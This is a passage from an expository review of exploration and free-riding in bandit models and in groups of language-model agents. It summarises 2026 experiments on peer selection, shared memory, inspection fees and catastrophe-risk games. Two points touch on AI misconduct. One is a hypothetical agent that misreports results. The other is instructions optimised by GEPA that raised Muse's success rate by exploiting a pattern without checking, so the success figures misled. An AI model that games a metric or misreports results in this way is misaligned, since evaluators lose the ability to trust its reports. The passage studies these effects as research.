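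The mechanism, called CAOS, gives the agents a joint learning algorithm to follow. At the start of each round, every agent compares the reward it can expect from continuing in the group with what it could earn alone. It leaves for good if the group offers no advantage. The remaining agents carry out the trials that the algorithm assigns to them and then exchange information in three steps:

- Each agent shows the others which option it used.
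- Agents that followed the algorithm show each other their results.
- Each agent forwards all the results it has just received to the others.

Agents show their choices before sharing results because otherwise one of them could skip its assigned trial, use the option that looked best, collect the others' results and then leave. When choices are shown first, such an agent gets none of those results. The forwarding step prevents an agent from giving different information to different partners to influence when they leave.

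If all m agents follow the UCB algorithm, each agent's regret is at most on the order of (K log T)/(mΔ) + K, where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and Δ is the difference between the best two options. The part of this bound that grows with T is inversely proportional to m, so for ten agents it is a tenth of what it would be for one.

A group must share exploration evenly to keep its members. Barnea and colleagues describe an algorithm that picks one agent at random to do most of the exploring. That agent has twice the regret it would have alone. Before the choice, every agent expects to gain from joining, but the chosen agent leaves as soon as it learns its role. The algorithm then picks another, which also leaves, and this continues until everyone is learning alone. CAOS therefore gives a weaker guarantee for algorithms that assign different roles. It limits each agent's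 regret to what the agent would have under the algorithm if, in every round, it did as badly as the worst-placed member of the group.

CAOS depends on agents being able to verify each other's choices and results, for example through signed records from the environment, so an agent can withhold a result but can't invent one. Barnea and colleagues leave open what happens if agents can misreport their results. An agent that had an accident might then claim a success, and the others couldn't check the claim or learn from the accident.

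## Language-model agents in groups

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions such as running code or asking another agent for help. Developers increasingly run many of these agents together. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) mentions that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a problem about the equations of fluid flow. How far the results from bandit models apply to such groups depends on how closely the agents resemble the learners in those models.

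### What the bandit models assume

| Learners in the bandit models | Language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Each pursues a known reward | The prompt or the training sets the goal, and agents may not follow it consistently |
| Everyone knows who can see which actions and results | Developers decide what text each agent receives |
| Beliefs follow Bayes' rule | An option's name or the wording of the task can also change an agent's choice |
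| Each values its future payoffs | An agent may have no use for information once its conversation ends |
| Each decides and learns separately | Copies of a model tend to act alike and may learn from the same data |

Developers can choose something close to the cooperation weight. Agents working on one company's project are meant to be full partners, while agents that trade or bid for different owners may be self-interested or even rivals.

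How agents learn affects a group's exploration as much as their goals do. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change during a conversation, so an agent can use an earlier result only while the text describing it is in the model's input. If two copies of a model are in separate conversations, neither can learn from the other's trials unless software passes on the results.

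Language-model agents can share a memory by writing what worked into a file that later agents read before they start. These agents resemble the users in the model by Banihashem and colleagues, where each user makes a few attempts and can see what all earlier users tried. If each agent tries only to do well on its own task, the group can give up on a good option too early, even with complete records.

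### When many copies act as one learner

Training changes a model's weights, and therefore the behaviour of every copy. Suppose ten copies each make 100 choices and pick the risky option 5% of the time, or about 50 times in total. If the developer uses all the results in one training update, the effect is on average the same as if one copy had made all 1,000 choices.

Copies of a model with the same weights cannot free-ride on each other's exploration, because they all follow the same rule. If training makes one copy hold back in a given situation, it makes all of them hold back.

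This remains true if training compares the copies with each other. One method used in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) credits each attempt with its own reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. When the attempts are independent, a copy's choice doesn't affect the average subtracted from its reward. The update is therefore the same, on average, as if training had used each copy's own reward, even though the formula looks like the payoff of pure rivals.

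The pooled copies still differ from the forward-looking single learner in the breakthrough model because they make all their trials before any copy can use the first result. If the risky option causes an accident in one of every ten uses, 50 trials cause about five accidents, whereas a learner that stopped after the first accident would have only one.

Ordinary training also rewards an attempt only for its own payoff, not for what later copies learn from it. A few early accidents can then produce the hot stove effect in the whole population at once. If they push the share of risky choices from 5% down to 0.1%, the next 1,000 choices will include only about one risky one, which is unlikely to show that the early results were bad luck.

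Models that different companies train on their own data remain separate learners. Copies of the same model also remain separate learners if nobody uses their results for training. This is the case in most experiments with groups of agents, where the weights stay fixed and the agents learn only from the text they receive.

### How well one agent explores

If a group of agents explores too little, the cause may be the group or the agents themselves. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that language models explored too little in simple bandit problems. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses their set-up and measures how often an agent in effect abandons the best option, never choosing it in the second half of a run.

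Some newer models explore well as long as the options have meaningless names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a repeated choice among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In some runs, the options had random names such as "f4tjo5". In others, they were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

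The table shows the results for a task in which the agent chose among farm fields. A regret of 0 means that the agent always chose the best field, and 1 means that it always chose the worst.

| | Random names | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB1, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

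In these runs, each field gave the same reward every time, so one trial of each was enough to find the best one. OLMo still spent most of its turns on the field called "Highest", which gave the least. Gemini resisted the swapped names here, but in a task about recommending clothes, misleading descriptions raised its regret to 0.56. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten runs.

An agent may keep using a dangerous option because its name sounds safe, or never try a good one because its name sounds dangerous. This cannot happen in the bandit models, because their options differ only in their rewards.

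The models also explored much more and relied less on the names when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, which made the averages negative (−25, −50 and −75). This subtraction leaves the problem the same for a learner that maximises reward. An agent may therefore leave a harmful option sooner if it receives accidents as negative numbers than if it receives them as small positive rewards.

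### Choosing whom to ask

Agents in a group may have to explore each other, trying different peers to learn how reliable they are. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent passed simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each of 50 rounds, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be worth testing further.

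This experiment in effect tests one agent exploring alone, because the peers are the options it chooses between. Choi and colleagues ran it 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and then ask it almost every time, and in many runs it was the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two in several variants, but it often settled just as firmly.

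Picking the worse peer is an easy mistake to make here, because even after 25 questions to each, the better peer would have more correct answers only about three-quarters of the time. The mistake also has a small effect, since always asking the worse peer yields only five fewer correct answers on average over 50 rounds. A variant in which one peer was right 10% of the time and the other 50% gives stronger evidence of poor exploration, because Qwen still often asked the worse peer nearly all its questions.

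Choi and colleagues also tested whether the agent lacked a strategy or couldn't carry one out. In a version with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Qwen without help was mostly asking the worse peer by the end of half its runs. This fell to 23% of runs when the prompt included the formula for UCB1, and to none when a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to act on them.

The proposed remedy, MACE, uses an algorithm instead of the language model to choose the peer. The algorithm scores each peer by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted usefulness of an exchange, then picks the peer with the highest score. The prediction uses the peer's past results and how much its latest answer differs from the agent's own answer and from everyone else's. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience with that peer in similar situations.

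One test of MACE used a group of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with different documents, only some of which helped to answer the question. In a second group, GPT-5 and three smaller models answered mathematics and science questions. Without MACE, agents in the first group that were told to balance exploration and exploitation did worse than agents that chose peers at random. In the second group, GPT-5 asked the same 7-billion-parameter model in 294 of 297 exchanges on the science questions.

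Agents had lower regret with MACE than with instructions, random choice or fixed partners. They kept this advantage after the algorithm stopped learning and on a new set of questions. Choi and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the expected regret of a selector that never explores grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. They proved that MACE's regret grows no faster than √T log T, under assumptions that include a linear relationship between its inputs and the rewards.

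MACE learns from scores that compare the agents' answers with the correct ones. That works for exam questions, but agents facing an unfamiliar hazard may have no such scores until something goes wrong.

### Copying what others find

Jha and colleagues come closest to comparing a group with lone learners. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds, and each tried to maximise its own reward. Before each choice, an agent could look at another agent's previous choice and payoff. In the control condition, the same models could not look at other agents' choices or payoffs.

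An agent could look without using up a turn, but thinking about what it saw counted against its budget of 4,096 tokens per round. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. An agent that ran out of tokens before choosing an option earned nothing in that round.

A version of UCB that also chose which agents to watch earned about 0.26 more per round than one that learned alone, so the other agents' results were useful. The language models gained little from watching others, and one did worse when it watched.

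| Effect of being able to watch others | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

With just eight runs per model, the fall in reward per token is statistically significant only for GPT-OSS after correction for multiple comparisons.

The agents usually copied good options. When a GPT-OSS agent copied an option, it was better than the best one the agent had found itself in 93% of the cases that Jha and colleagues could compare. But the groups soon settled on good options they had seen and tried far fewer of the 25 options than isolated agents did, so they were less likely to find better ones. Qwen's agents also used so much of their budget deciding whether and whom to watch that they completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they played alone.

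Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. In one variant, they set aside half of each agent's budget for making the choice. In another, they stopped agents from watching in 15% of rounds and made them try something new. Neither change closed the gap with the isolated agents.

The agents could have searched more narrowly because they were free-riding, or because they were greedy, like the customers described earlier, who never explored on purpose. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't vary what agents expect from each other.

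A second experiment tested shared memory. The agents wrote instructions for solving their tasks, called skill files, which other agents could copy and revise. With shared files, GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 1.3 percentage points higher accuracy during learning, and GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens to learn. Neither model clearly did better than it did with isolated agents that had spent the same number of tokens. By the end, most agents' files descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions, so a flaw in one of those revisions could have spread to much of the group.

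Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how many others each agent could watch. Groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played six games for 20 rounds. In the discovery game, a safe option paid 10, while an unknown option cost 8 to use and paid 24, for a net gain of 16. The agents didn't know the unknown option's value, but they knew it was the same for everyone, so one agent's trial could benefit the whole group.

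Ilami and Heydari do not make clear what the agents could learn from each other. They state that a link to another agent shows its past choices but never its payoffs. They also state that one agent's exploration reveals the option's value to any observer, and their summary of the game includes a message to the whole group about the best reward found so far. If the agents received that message, everyone knew the option's value after the first trial, with or without links, and the links could only show who was using the option.

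The group's total payoff, discounted by 5% per round, was 1,823 without links and 2,031 when everyone could watch everyone else. It would have been 1,283 if all ten agents had always used the safe option, and 2,053 if they had always used the unknown one. Agents without links achieved 70% of the possible gain over always using the safe option, and fully linked agents achieved 97%.

Free-riding evidently didn't prevent discovery in this game, but the unknown option paid more than the safe one from the first trial, so the first agent to try it sacrificed nothing. Every later use of that option also counted as exploring, so the payoffs mainly show how quickly a good option spread. Ilami and Heydari tested only one small model and included no single-agent condition.

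### Paying for information that helps someone else

Malenfant studied two agents that can each protect the other by giving something up. Each agent has to choose from its own list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it must pay a fee to do so. An agent that pays can post a warning but gives up the chance to earn a reward on a question of its own. This is inspection rather than exploration, because nobody has to try the unsafe option to identify it, but the temptation to free-ride is the same as in exploration.

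In one experiment, Malenfant fixed the other agent's behaviour so that the team succeeded if the agent under test paid and failed if it didn't. Paying cost the fee, k, plus 0.35 in lost reward. Success was worth 1 to the two agents together, and the agent under test received a share a of it. It therefore gained by paying only if

a > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, paying costs 0.45 and brings the team 1, so the team always benefits. But an agent that receives 40% of the gain does better by keeping its own reward.

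Malenfant tested five models at nine different fees, with 3,015 decisions per model. Three of the models switched close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they paid when paying would leave them 0.05 worse off, no better or worse off, and 0.05 better off.

| | 0.05 worse off | Equal | 0.05 better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
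| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

Opus was less selfish than its figures suggest, because it paid in 46% of the decisions where paying was against its own interest. Fable 5 paid in 98% of such decisions, and Muse Spark 1.1 paid more than half the time at every setting. All five models could identify which choice would earn them more. In their written explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

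GPT-5.6 Sol was less selfish when both agents could decide freely. In that game, each agent gets 0.65 − k if both pay the fee k and 0.35 if neither does, so both are better off paying at any fee below 0.30. But an agent whose partner pays gets 0.50 by not paying, which is more than it would get by paying if the fee is above 0.15. Self-interested agents would therefore not both pay in equilibrium above that fee. Sol's behaviour was closer to that of a cooperating pair. It paid 99% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40.

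Gemma-2-2B paid for information in 78% of cases, but correct information reached the other agent that needed it in only 9%. At the standard fee of 0.10, the team succeeded every time with Sol, 78% of the time with Opus, 22% with Muse and never with Fable. Muse and Fable gave more than half of their replies in an invalid format, so their failures don't necessarily show that they chose not to help.

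A group can also avoid harm without checking for it. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it paid to check fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, and the new instructions told the agents to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Someone who counted only the unsafe choices in the original game would have wrongly concluded that the group was well informed.

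Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, runs each training case several times with the same visible information but different unsafe options. It gives credit for paying only if the information gained improves the result in every version. With the resulting instructions, Muse and Opus paid and succeeded every time, whichever pattern the game followed. Three smaller models still often failed to pass on the information or act on it.

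Watching others can also lead agents to contribute less. In Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game, each token an agent gave to the group returned 0.5 to that agent and 5 to the group in total. The total payoffs imply that agents gave away about 66% of their tokens when they couldn't watch each other and 29% when everyone could watch everyone. In both this game and the discovery game, agents moved towards what they had seen others do. This helped the group when the others were using a good option and hurt it when they were keeping their tokens.

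### Agents that respond weakly to risk

In the bandit models, a learner changes its behaviour when the probability of harm crosses a cutoff. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this probability when given its exact value. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

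At a risk of 10%, players who contribute nothing keep 36 units on average, while players who share the cost of reaching the target keep 20. At 90%, contributing nothing leaves only 4. The group should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below one half. When the risk is higher, each player should contribute 20 units, so that the group reaches the target exactly.

Groups of six copies of the same model played under several sets of instructions. The usual instructions didn't state a goal for the individual player. Another set stated that only a player's own final payoff mattered. Each figure in the table is the average contribution per player over ten games.

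| | Usual instructions, no risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

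Under the usual instructions, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 at every risk above zero. With a stated goal, only Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk to a full share at 90%. In an earlier experiment, groups of people playing under the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

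A strong dislike of risk could justify a full contribution at 10% risk, but no gain to the player or the group justifies one at zero risk. Not knowing which strategy pays more is also a poor explanation. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate conversations which strategy would pay more on average, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk, yet their contributions in the game stayed almost the same.

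The models responded to each other, though not always to their own advantage. In a group with five Grok players, who gave far more than necessary, Luna contributed only 10.5 units. With five scripted partners who always gave the maximum, Grok contributed another 16 units on average after the target was safe. The game didn't display the running total, so some of this waste may come from addition errors.

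Results from groups made up of one model poorly predicted how mixed groups would do. Groups of only Gemini players reached the target in every game. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

The players know the risk, so they have nothing to explore, and the game can't show how agents learn about a hazard. But its results cast doubt on predictions that depend on a precise cutoff. An agent that contributes the same amount whether the probability of disaster is 10% or 90% may also fail to stop exploring when its belief falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

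### Predictions without a direct test

These experiments bear on only some of the mechanisms from the earlier sections.

| Prediction | Evidence from language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Learners hold back when their private gain is too small | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra with one choice and known payoffs, less so for three others |
| Learners give up on a good option too early | Yes, for single agents choosing between two peers |
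| Greedy learners with a shared record explore too little | Consistent with the narrower search in one bandit experiment, which has other possible causes |
| One learner's exploration encourages others to explore | No test in these experiments |
| Shared accident reports prevent repeated accidents | No test in these experiments |
| Pure rivals avoid options that a lone learner would try | No test in these experiments |

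None of them compares rivals with a lone learner on a hazardous option. The earlier example would make a suitable game for this comparison. Its risky option gains 1 or loses 1.5, and a lone learner should try it but two pure rivals should not. The losses are only points, so nobody would be harmed.

Such a test would need a third group of agents, told to maximise their own reward, to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of other agents being present. It would also need neutral names for the options and enough single-agent runs to measure how often the model explores when alone. If a model avoids the risky option even when alone, its behaviour with a rival is weak evidence about the effect of rivalry.

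The strongest models in these studies have been tested the least on exploration. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 appear only in Malenfant's game, where an agent can buy a fact but never has to try an option to learn about it. The bandit experiments used GPT-5, GPT-4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and open models, most of them small. None of the studies includes the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in September 2026.
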